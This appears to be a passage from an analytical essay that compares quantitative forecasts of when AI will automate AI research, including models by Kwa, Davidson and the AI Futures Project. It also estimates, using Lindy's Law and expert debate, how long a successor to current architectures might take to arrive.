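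f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and *v* is the speed of automation. Across Kwa's range for *v*, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

Compute affects research output more than labour does in this model. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Automating 99% of tasks then multiplies effective labour by 100 but research output by only about 2.6. Growing compute 2.6-fold a year nearly doubles research output every year, with or without automation.

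Diminishing returns work against both. The yearly percentage growth in *S* is proportional to research output divided by S^β. If β is 0.5, developers need twice the research output to keep the same growth rate once algorithms are four times as efficient. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1.

Near full automation in Kwa's model, the share of tasks left for people shrinks by a factor of S^v, so better algorithms multiply research output by S^(vα), while the difficulty of further progress is multiplied by S^β. Without extra compute or staff, the loop therefore accelerates only if *v* × α is greater than β. Within Kwa's ranges, *v* × α is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so this never happens. Research output still rises several hundredfold by 2035 in most of his simulations, largely because compute keeps growing.

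A rough calculation shows where his date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Going from the middle of that range to 99% takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. If algorithms improve fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. In the full model, compute growth slows after 2029 and improvements get harder to find, so the median date falls in 2032, though the note gives both the middle and the end of 2032.

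### Three models of automated research

Kwa's model simplifies an earlier one by AI Futures Project, which built on work by Tom Davidson. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to all of it. His best guess was that being able to automate all of it requires 10,000 times the effective compute needed for 20%, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

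In Davidson's full simulation, developers took about 12 years to cross this gap without help from AI. They took about five years when AI could take over research on software and chips and also raise economic output, which increased the money available for training. When he varied all the inputs, the median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than 10 months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

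Effective compute has since grown much faster than Davidson expected. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in just under four years, even if AI's help with research never increased. The faster effective compute grows from other causes, the less time AI's growing help can save.

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, separates coding, which covers building and running experiments, from research taste, which is the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. The model's first stage ends with an automated coder, the second with an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and the third with superintelligence.

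This separation changes how strong the feedback can become. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a developer can run, so extra coders soon run short of compute. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so a developer with better taste gets more from the same compute. By default, the model sets the taste of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7 times that of the median researcher, and lets AI taste keep rising beyond that.

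Improvements in taste alone could then make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the one before. This happened in 38% of the simulations that used the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, but with his median estimates, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Kwa's model doesn't produce this runaway acceleration, partly because it has no separate factor for taste. He regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and leaves out later, superhuman taste.

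With Lifland's estimates, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2085. These dates were several years later than those from the group's previous model, mostly because in the new model AI helps less before coding is fully automated.

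| Model | Main inputs | Event and median date | Where it assumes that current architectures keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Compute needed for AGI, based on biology; spending; progress in chips and software | AI able to do virtually all cognitive tasks: 2043 | States outright that AGI comes from scaling and improving the current paradigm |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 33 parameters, including METR's time horizon, experiment compute and research taste | Automated coder: late 2030 with Lifland's estimates | Extrapolates the time horizons of language models to find the effective compute required |
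| METR, February 2026 | 8 parameters, including present automation, *v* and β | 99% automation of AI research: 2032 | Lets *f* rise towards 100% as effective compute grows |

The agreement between the two later models on the early 2030s is much weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because the dates in the table refer to different events, the models share much of their structure, and Kwa took his parameter values partly from other timeline models.

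Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down or progress "hits a wall". Progress would hit a wall, in his sense, if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, no architectural breakthrough occurred, and developers found nothing new worth spending on. He thinks this is unlikely because developers have already found several things to scale in turn: pre-training, training on human preferences, reinforcement learning for agents, and longer reasoning. One or two more could keep progress going.

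Someone who doubts that language models suffice is predicting a wall of roughly this kind, so Kwa's claim is not an argument against their view. His equations can represent the doubt. If language models could never do more than 80% of research tasks, *f* would level off at 0.8 however much compute developers added. People would get through the remaining work five times as fast, but they would never reach the hundredfold gain that comes with 99% automation.

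### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

A forecast of automated research can depend heavily on the shape of one curve. A computational physicist who writes as titotal showed this in 2025 by examining the code of AI Futures Project's earlier model, the one behind *AI 2027*. The model forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, and it gave a little under half its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

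If the horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on, the infinite series of doublings takes 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its initial value. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

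Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that the model's equation for how much AI helps researchers implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI assistance at 3% to 30%. Titotal then fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of only a few months. Titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model.

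Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that there was a bug in the code that modeled how much AI helps researchers, and paid the critic titotal $500 for finding the errors. Fixing that bug moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They defended using an imperfect model for decisions because the alternative is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, even if only that nothing will change.

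They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and that a trend can reach infinity with finite effective compute only if later doublings take less of it than earlier ones. They also expected the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, to carry over from one long task to another.

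This defence works only if language models will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Whether they will is close to the question of whether current architectures suffice, so the curve assumes an answer to it. Even if they will, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Titotal was right that the data can't settle this, and the December 2025 model has the same weakness. Kwa found that changing the parameter for whether doublings get easier or harder could move that model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which is why he left time horizons out of his own model.

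Kokotajlo also tested a steady exponential instead. With his other estimates unchanged, this moved his forecast for the automated coder back five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months that METR's data have shown since reinforcement learning took off, the forecast was 2030. Most of the difference between these two dates comes from which part of the past he extrapolated.

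### How much AI speeds up research today

Measurements of how much AI currently speeds up research would be a better basis for a forecast than the shape of a curve, but they are scarce and easy to misread. Lifland's estimates implied that AI made software research 1.1 times as fast at the end of 2025. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 it made research labour between 1.33 and 2 times as productive. Kwa's figures describe only labour, so they can't be compared directly with Lifland's, which describes research as a whole. At the middle of Kwa's range for α, his figures correspond to research that is 1.06 to 1.16 times as fast, which agrees well with Lifland's.

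METR estimates a rough doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tests in autumn 2026, which suggests a much larger effect than Kwa's model predicts. Under Kwa's middle values, AI would have to be doing about 85% of research tasks to account for even a 1.5-fold speed-up. Starting from the middle of his range for January, his model reaches only about 54% by October.

Kwa may have underestimated how much of the work AI does, or how much labour matters compared with compute. A third possibility is that well-specified tests exaggerate the gain because they reward the work AI does best. The models do worse on tasks that require judgement, so this is probably at least part of the explanation, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from telling how much it explains. Forecasters should probably raise their estimate of today's feedback above the 1.1 of December 2025, but not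 adopt the full factor of two.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. A reader of the AI Futures Model pointed out that AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, at least 18 months before coding systems could help researchers much. Kokotajlo attributed that acceleration mostly to the temporary surge in reinforcement learning.

The share of code that AI writes is an even less reliable guide. By one estimate, AI wrote more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but most of that code had little value. When code costs almost nothing to produce, developers produce more of it, including scripts that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. This extra code raises AI's share without replacing much human work.

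Kwa suggests better ways to measure *f*. Researchers could run randomised trials in which some engineers work with AI and others without it, or they could judge the difficulty of tasks in records of real use. Repeating such a trial over several years would also reveal *v*, one of the two quantities that most affect his date. If a study of this kind were run every six months, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from it than from time horizons. Researchers can't feasibly test Kwa's model on the past, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

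It is also unclear how much a shortage of compute would slow automated researchers. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour with a fixed amount of compute could speed up research by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 201. Some forecasters doubt that there is a hard limit, because the ratio of researchers to compute has changed by several orders of magnitude in the past without a shortage of either halting progress. However, researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, and the number of these that a developer can run has grown much more slowly than its compute. If so, the past record is weaker evidence against a hard limit.

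### Whether language models could find their successor

Kokotajlo argues that language models might fall short of AGI and still discover the system that reaches it. He accepts that current systems may lack continual learning and need too much data, but he isn't sure that either weakness would stop them from automating AI research. To compensate, a company could have the systems save notes, retrain them often, and pool what thousands of deployed copies learn. On this view, scaled-up versions of today's systems could automate almost all AI research, and new paradigms would soon follow.

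Byrnes disagrees, because he expects language models to be just another research tool in the search for a new paradigm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says he might not care if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after that paradigm appears. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate its first impressive results from superintelligence, whereas in *AI 2027* AI systems do the equivalent of millions of person-years. If he is right, automation could shorten the search, but there would be little research left to speed up afterwards.

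Byrnes's comparison with ordinary tools is harder to sustain given his belief that the new paradigm will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. Compute is the main constraint on automated research, but these experiments need little of it, so a company could run an enormous number of them. Byrnes therefore has to claim that language models cannot do this research well, because otherwise it would be among the first kinds they transformed.

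Thane Ruthenis, who like Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different paradigm, separates the possibilities more finely. He distinguishes four scenarios and gives each a rough probability:

| Scenario | What language models can do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Already awake" | They are already generally intelligent and will improve smoothly to superintelligence | 5% |
| "Impending awakening" | They will become generally intelligent after a sudden jump | 10% |
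| "Sleepwalking singularity" | They never become generally intelligent but automate research on language models | 5% |
| "Dead to the world" | They do neither, and people still set the pace of research | 80% |

Ruthenis is pessimistic because one kind of failure has persisted through each new generation of models. Models that complete tasks lasting hours have fallen for trick questions that take a person a minute or two, and have repeated the same answer when told to reconsider. He still gives the third scenario some weight because most results in language model research can be checked. A company can measure whether a training run lowered the error, so it can discard failures and try again without trusting any single system. He thinks this process would eventually produce something powerful and strange that still couldn't come up with a new idea.

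None of his scenarios describes a language model that lacks general intelligence but invents a successor, because he thinks the ability to innovate is what current systems lack. Greenblatt considers this possibility much more likely. His estimates imply a 35% chance that language models automate AI research but don't themselves scale to superintelligence. They disagree about whether inventing a learning algorithm requires general intelligence or is a specialised skill that a system can have while being very bad at running a company.

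November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle this. Ruthenis had allowed for language models automating formal mathematics in all four scenarios, since a model can search a huge store of known techniques without inventing a concept. He also thought that making proofs easier to produce might speed up research on the theory of learning, and so help people find a new paradigm even if the models never found one. The proof makes this indirect route more credible. Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work is also consistent with AI automating execution before taste.

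### The skills that the search requires

To find a new architecture, researchers have to notice what current systems lack, think of a mechanism that might supply it, build and test a small version, and decide whether a modest early result justifies a larger experiment. METR's time horizons mostly measure the building and testing. The other skills are part of research taste, which has no comparable series of measurements.

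AI Futures Project had to estimate the growth of AI's research taste indirectly, from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. To estimate how much taste varies among people, it relied partly on a survey with 12 respondents. In his comments on the model, Kwa wrote that somebody should run experiments on research taste and that this had become possible. Until such experiments produce results, forecasts of the second stage depend mainly on judgement.

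A program can automatically score part of the search for a successor to the transformer by training each candidate at several sizes, fitting a scaling law and comparing the slopes. Ranking candidates by their results at one small size might discard the best one, since an advantage like the transformer's grows with scale. Language models should be able to run these comparisons well, and the method would suit finding a successor that learns from the same text as a transformer but improves faster with compute.

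A successor that matters because it can do something new is much harder to find this way. Suppose the missing ability is to keep learning for a year in an unfamiliar job. The error on a fixed body of text may not measure that ability at all, so the researcher first has to design a test that does. Designing tests is one of the skills models did badly at in METR's small trial.

Taste may also transfer poorly from one architecture to the next. Researchers acquire it largely by running experiments, and a model can absorb much of it from papers, but recent papers are mostly about transformers. One commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that taste loses value as a field moves away from the experiments that formed it. If so, AI could match the best researchers at improving language models and still be a poor judge of ideas for replacing them. A high level of automation across AI research would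 then overstate how much of the search for replacements is automated.

### If automation stays partial

Complete automation of AI research would by definition include the search for a new architecture. Based on the evidence about whether current architectures suffice, the estimated chance that they completely automate AI research before a successor arrives is about 75%. In the remaining 25% of cases, people would still do part of the work, and the forecaster needs to know how much AI would speed up their search.

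Kwa's equation gives a rough answer. The table below shows the speed-up if *f* stops rising at each of three levels. The middle column uses a labour exponent of 0.21, from the middle of his ranges, which suits research that needs a lot of compute. The last column uses 0.5, the AI Futures Model's default for the returns to adding more coders in parallel, which suits toy-model research where compute is hardly a constraint.

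| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Speed-up if compute is scarce | Speed-up if compute is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 4.5 times |

The estimate should use the share of tasks AI can automate in the search for a successor to current architectures, which is probably lower than the share for AI research as a whole. A forecaster who accepts Byrnes's comparison with ordinary research tools should choose a speed-up factor close to 1. Someone who expects language models to do nearly everything except choose the research direction could justify 3 or 4. About 1.5 is a reasonable central estimate, because AI already does much of the coding but is worst at the tasks this search needs most.

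## Estimating the delay if a new architecture is needed

A forecaster who gives language models a 75% chance of automating AI research leaves a 25% chance that a successor architecture has to come first, and needs a second probability distribution for how long that successor will take. Published guesses range from a few years to half a century, mainly because forecasters disagree about how many ideas are missing.

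The wait for a new architecture is measured from today, because people are already looking for one. Suppose a forecaster expected language models to automate AI research in 2030, but now thinks that they can't and that a successor is 15 years away. Her new date is about 2042, roughly 15 years from now. Adding the 15 years to 2030 would give 2045, which wrongly assumes that nobody will start looking for a successor until 2030.

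### Four stages

The wait has four parts. Discovery ends when someone has built a small system that learns in the new way. Recognition ends when a developer with a lot of compute commits to scaling it up. Scaling up ends when that developer has trained a version about as large as the leading models of the day. The last part runs from the new system's first impressive results to the forecast event.

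| Stage | Past examples | Would existing data centres shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Multi-layer perceptron (1967) to modern deep learning (2010): 43 years. Deep learning to the transformer (2017): 7 years | Only if the idea needs large experiments |
| Recognition | Transformer (2017) to OpenAI's first GPT model (2018): 1 year. LeCun's JEPA proposal (2022) to a billion-dollar company built on it (2026): 4 years | A little, because trying an idea becomes cheaper |
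| Scaling up | First GPT model (2018) to GPT-4 (2023): 5 years | Yes, by most of its length |
| First results to the event | Chess programs, from their first human tournament (1967) to beating the world champion (1997): 30 years | Partly |

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on it. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that most of this time went into scaling up, which developers would not have to repeat. Byrnes similarly argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that between 2018 and 2023 companies also had to build huge data centres and train many engineers. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a twenty-fifth of the largest run in 2025. A developer could therefore scale a new kind of system up to GPT-4's size without building more data centres. The developer would save less time if today's chips were poorly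 suited to the new system's arithmetic.

Researchers have sometimes taken much longer to recognize a promising idea than they did with the transformer. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple neural network, in the late 1950s. By 1971, according to Transformer, most of the field preferred programs with hand-written rules, and Byrnes notes that deep learning was still a backwater in 2012. Far more people are looking for new ideas now, with far more money, but a new idea also has to compete with language models. Byrnes expects a successor to attract little attention or revenue until it does something language models can't.

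### Alexander's calculation

Alexander also proposed a way to estimate when the discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of a visitor who shouldn't expect a geyser to erupt in the next hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but probably should if it last erupted ten minutes ago.

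The formula follows from assuming that the forecaster looks at a random moment in the gap between two advances and has no idea how long such gaps usually are. The fraction of the gap that has already passed, *u*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *a* years have passed, the whole gap is *a*/*u* years long. The remaining wait is *t* years or less whenever *u* is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*), so:

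P(next advance within *t* years) = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years (3/12) and a 50% chance within nine (9/18). Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so *a* is 16 for an advance of that size, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

He concluded that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take the next few years seriously, because the formula gives a 25% chance of the discovery within three to five years, about when believers in language models expect AGI. But it also gives a 25% chance that the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one comparable to deep learning takes more than 48.

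### Testing the calculation

The answer depends on which past advance the forecaster counts from:

| Last comparable advance | Years ago in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
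| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

All four are on Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries. He chose the middle two, and he has a reason to leave out the first row, because reasoning models count as part of current architectures and so that row doesn't date a change of architecture. He has less reason to leave out the last row. The transformer is a fair comparison for LeCun's objection but not for Marcus's, because no advance from outside deep learning has succeeded since neural networks took over the field.

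People who draw up such a list already know which ideas worked. In 2018, few would have listed the transformer alongside deep learning, and an equally important idea from 2024 might be just as obscure today. If such an idea exists, the formula estimates the wait for a discovery that has already happened.

Alexander restricts Lindy's Law to cases of true ignorance, and forecasters do know something about AI research. The number of researchers has grown very fast, and AI systems are starting to help them, but the easiest ideas may already have been found. He thinks these effects usually cancel out in a growing field, but that AI research has grown so unusually that Lindy's Law should give an upper bound on the wait.

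Counting research effort instead of years could shorten the estimated delay considerably. If, for illustration, effort has grown 20% a year since 2017 and keeps growing at that rate, and each unit of effort is as productive as the last, then matching the work of the previous nine years would take just over three years. The 50% point would fall from nine years to the same figure. If ideas become harder to find at the same rate as effort grows, the 50% point stays at nine years.

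A more serious problem is that the formula predicts an advance as large as the transformer, which may not be enough for AGI. The transformer was an enormous improvement on recurrent networks, but this calculation assumes it wasn't enough. If the next advance of that size has an even chance of being enough, the probability of having what AGI requires is about 12% within three years and 25% within nine. Later advances would add a little to the nine-year figure.

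AGI might also require two separate advances, such as one that lets a system keep learning for years and one that lets it learn from far less data. If they are independent and researchers look for both at once, the chance that both arrive within nine years is 50% × 50%, or 25%, and it takes nearly 22 years to reach 50%. If work on the second can't begin until the first is complete, and each search has the same distribution of waiting times, the nine-year chance falls to about 18%. If the same research is likely to produce both, the nine-year chance is higher than 25%.

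### How much work follows the first results

In June 2025, Byrnes expected the next paradigm in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, but added that nobody really knows. He replies to people who find this too soon that GPT-4 arrived only five years after the first large language models. For those who find it too late, his answer is that good ideas can go undiscovered for a long time even when they look simple afterwards. His examples include wheels on suitcases and causal inference, the mathematics of telling causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked it out. Judging by where researchers are now, he doubts that anyone will develop the next paradigm in under five years.

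Almost all of this wait would be spent discovering the new architecture. Byrnes expects 0 to 30 person-years of research after the first impressive results, which would take 30 people at most a year. He expects superintelligence within two years of those results, and thinks a single training run could pass both points in the same week. He expects training from scratch to adult human level to take a couple of weeks.

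Byrnes's main reason is that language models learn mostly by imitating people. Imitation makes them useful early, but what people already know then limits them. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to do anything useful would be very hard. But he thinks that once it could reach human-level understanding this way, it would need only a little more work and training to go past that level. Researchers who got stuck could also look for the details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

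He also challenges people who expect a slow transition to say what would slow it down. The obstacle would have to keep a system from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work but still let it produce impressive results in the meantime, and he can't think of one that would.

Greenblatt answers that a first version would be inefficient, and that closing the efficiency gap with the brain would take real research. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, but reaching today's models still took many years of work. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, or train it on human data as well as on its own experience. Progress might then speed up relative to existing trends without a sudden jump.

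Board games partly support both of them. One version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours of training. But those hours don't include the time it took to develop the algorithm. As Greenblatt notes, programs took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go, and they played Go quite well with the help of imitating human games before anyone built one that didn't need to.

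He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. In practice, he expects slower gains around the level of top experts, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. Covering the whole distance at that rate would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

These figures imply a fairly short last stage. If effective compute for the successor grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch measured for language models, a 30-fold increase would take 1.4 years, a 300-fold increase 2.4 years, and a 40,000-fold increase 4.5 years. A developer that began with spare data centres could finish sooner.

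Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. People who hear a puzzling remark ask what it means, and Byrnes thinks a habit of repeating it instead would get in the way of understanding. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were fairly strong but about to be overtaken by something different. Greenblatt replied that this comparison fits his own view better, because it implies that language models would first automate a large share of human work, and that their successor would then beat the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computation.

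Greenblatt has the stronger argument here, because Byrnes's own comparison ends with a large company and a large data centre. But their disagreement matters much less for the date than for safety. Byrnes expects the last stage to take up to two years, and Greenblatt's figures suggest one to five, both of which are short compared with a discovery that could take decades.

### How many ideas are missing

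Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing existential risk from AI, argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, that a very capable mind depends on a large collection of algorithmic ideas. He says evolution found them by trying a huge variety of designs over an immense span of time, with rich feedback about which ones grew into capable minds. He thinks people have found few of these ideas, and not very impressive ones.

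He argues partly from how children learn. A child forms the concept of a chair mostly on her own and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model takes its concepts from what people have written. He therefore thinks success on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a model can form new concepts. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he asks people to prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten.

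Under Alexander's formula, the wait grows quickly with the number of missing ideas. If AGI needs five independent advances as large as the transformer, and researchers pursue them all in parallel, the formula gives a 25% chance that they will have found all five after 28 years and a 50% chance after 60. Benson-Tilsen did not say how many ideas are missing, and smaller ones would take less time to find, but a forecaster can arrive at a date late in the century without believing that AGI is impossibly hard.

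Demski put the chance of rapid, open-ended AI self-improvement by 2029 at about 50%. He argued that leading companies have already changed direction twice when an approach reached its limits, adding new training stages in 2022 and 2024. Another participant in the discussion had compared the search to whack-a-mole, with a new weakness appearing whenever researchers deal with an old one. Demski accepted the comparison but noted that capability researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that they don't have to fix every weakness themselves if models become good enough at AI research to take over the work.

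He also disputes that some of the weaknesses are fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears. Transformers trained on this amount have reached the level of GPT-2, with a few changes to the design and repeated passes over the same data.

Neither of Demski's examples involved a change to the network's design. They show that companies adapt quickly when they can keep most of what they have built, but a new architecture might require them to replace more of it. His argument about retries is sound, but it supports eventual success more than early success, because each retry takes time. Demski says that his median has moved between a few years and several decades depending on whom he had been talking to, which suggests that the available evidence does little to narrow the estimate.

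Others see no reason to expect a successor soon. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that language models are the only reason anyone has short timelines. If they are a dead end, their success doesn't mean the right idea is close, and neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Greenblatt answered that experiments at the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. He didn't think this justified much, though, and put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20% if progress in language models fizzles out.

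Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists, among common errors, the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, or making one small improvement after another. Small improvements can fail to reach a better design if every route to it first goes through worse ones. In that case, even a large and well-paid field could spend decades refining the wrong design.

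### Who is paying for alternatives

Investors began putting large sums into alternatives in 2026. AMI Labs, a world-model company that LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company is starting with fundamental research and, unlike a typical AI startup, won't have a product within months.

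David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, raised $1.1 billion for his startup Ineffable Intelligence at a $5.1 billion valuation, City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports. Silver wants to build agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, with little or no human text. He calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel" because it is a useful shortcut but the supply will run out.

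| Company | Founder | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict in an abstract space | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning from experience | $1.1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models, with a first product for designers and architects | $1 billion in a recent round |
| SpAItial | | World models | $13 million |

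The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* names two more researchers who have left to look for new approaches. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation. Like Silver, Tworek thinks continuous learning is one of the last missing pieces.

The three largest sums in the table total about $3.1 billion, roughly 0.3% of a year's capital spending on AI. But an early search for a new architecture doesn't need much money. At Greenblatt's 2025 price of $200,000 for a human lifetime's worth of computation, AMI Labs could pay for about 5,000 training runs of that size if it spent all its money on them.

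The results are modest so far. AMI Labs had no product and no research results of its own when it announced its funding, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In December 2025 LeCun and some of the engineers who later joined him had published VL-JEPA, a model that answers questions about images and video. It reportedly matched the best models of about its size (2 billion parameters) while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That saving is useful, but other models can already do the task. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the idea of predicting in an abstract space, but also found that current such models are still brittle.

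Most of the 2026 news about Ineffable concerns hiring and hardware. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the company hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders, several of them from Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep.

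At least two of these approaches have passed the recognition stage before completing the discovery stage. Investors have backed the founders' reputations and a research direction, but nobody has yet shown a small system that learns in the way AGI would require. When one appears, the company behind it will already have money and access to chips, so a forecaster can allow less time for recognition than history suggests. The amount raised is a poor guide to how close discovery is, and LeBrun himself predicted that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

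### What a stall would do to the search

Alexander thinks a stall in language models would cause only a short delay. As long as language models keep improving, leading companies have little reason to risk money on anything else. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried proposals they already had. He expects that one would work and progress would continue from where language models had left off.

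Alexander's own history of the airspeed record in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that new technology can keep a trend going for a while and then fail to. Jets replaced propellers, and each new type of engine carried the record past the limit of the one before. Then ramjets reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, nobody had enough reason to pay for a better engine, and the record still stands. AI has a much larger market than record-breaking aircraft, so companies would probably keep looking for a new architecture. But Alexander's estimate of a few months assumes that someone has already proposed a good enough one. If nobody has, the delay also includes the time it takes to discover it.

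A stall in language model progress would free researchers and chips for the search for a new architecture. Some researchers are already moving. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end. If many of his colleagues felt the same, the number of people working on alternatives could multiply within a year. Developers would also have chips they no longer needed for ever larger language models, and the price of renting compute would fall.

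Funding for new architectures would probably shrink if the language-model boom ended. Nvidia has invested in both AMI Labs and Ineffable, and Google has invested in Ineffable, partly because the boom lets them afford it. Investors who had lost money on one confident prediction of AGI might not want to fund another. The toy-model research that Byrnes has in mind would be the least affected, since it needs neither investors nor data centres.

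The two effects would also come at different times. Chips and laid-off researchers would be available immediately, whereas a loss of funding would slow research mostly after the existing money had run out. Suppose that a stall doubled the pace of the search for three years and then halved it from the present pace. The first ten years would include as much search as 9.5 years at the present pace, so the chance of a discovery within a decade would hardly change. The first twenty years would include only 14.5 years' worth. A stall is therefore a reason to widen the distribution, with more probability on both the next few years and the distant future, but not a clear reason to move its middle.

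### A central estimate

Greenblatt's 20% is a good starting point because it directly estimates the chance of AGI within ten years if language models fall short, and by AGI he means the full automation of AI research. If recognition takes one year, scaling up one year and the last stage two years, six of the ten years are left for discovery. In Alexander's formula, a 20% chance within six years corresponds to an *a* of 24. Starting from the transformer also gives 20% if the next advance of that size has an even chance of being enough, since 6/15 is 40% and half of that is 20%.

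AI systems could also speed up the search. The central estimate from the evidence on automated research is 1.5 times the present pace, which would shorten a 24-year search to 16 years. The table below applies this speed-up to three views of what is missing, adds the four years for the later stages, and counts from the start of 2027.

| What is missing | Median search at the present pace | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
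|---|---|---|---|
| One advance as large as the transformer | 9 years | 2033 | 2037 |
| Central case | 24 years | 2036 | 2047 |
| Five advances as large as the transformer | 60 years | 2050 | 2071 |

In the central case, there is a 25% chance the event happens after 2079. The estimate may be slightly too early, because Greenblatt probably allowed for some help from AI when he chose 20%. Without the speed-up, the central median moves to 2055. Cutting the later stages from four years to one, roughly as Byrnes expects, makes every date in the table only three years earlier.

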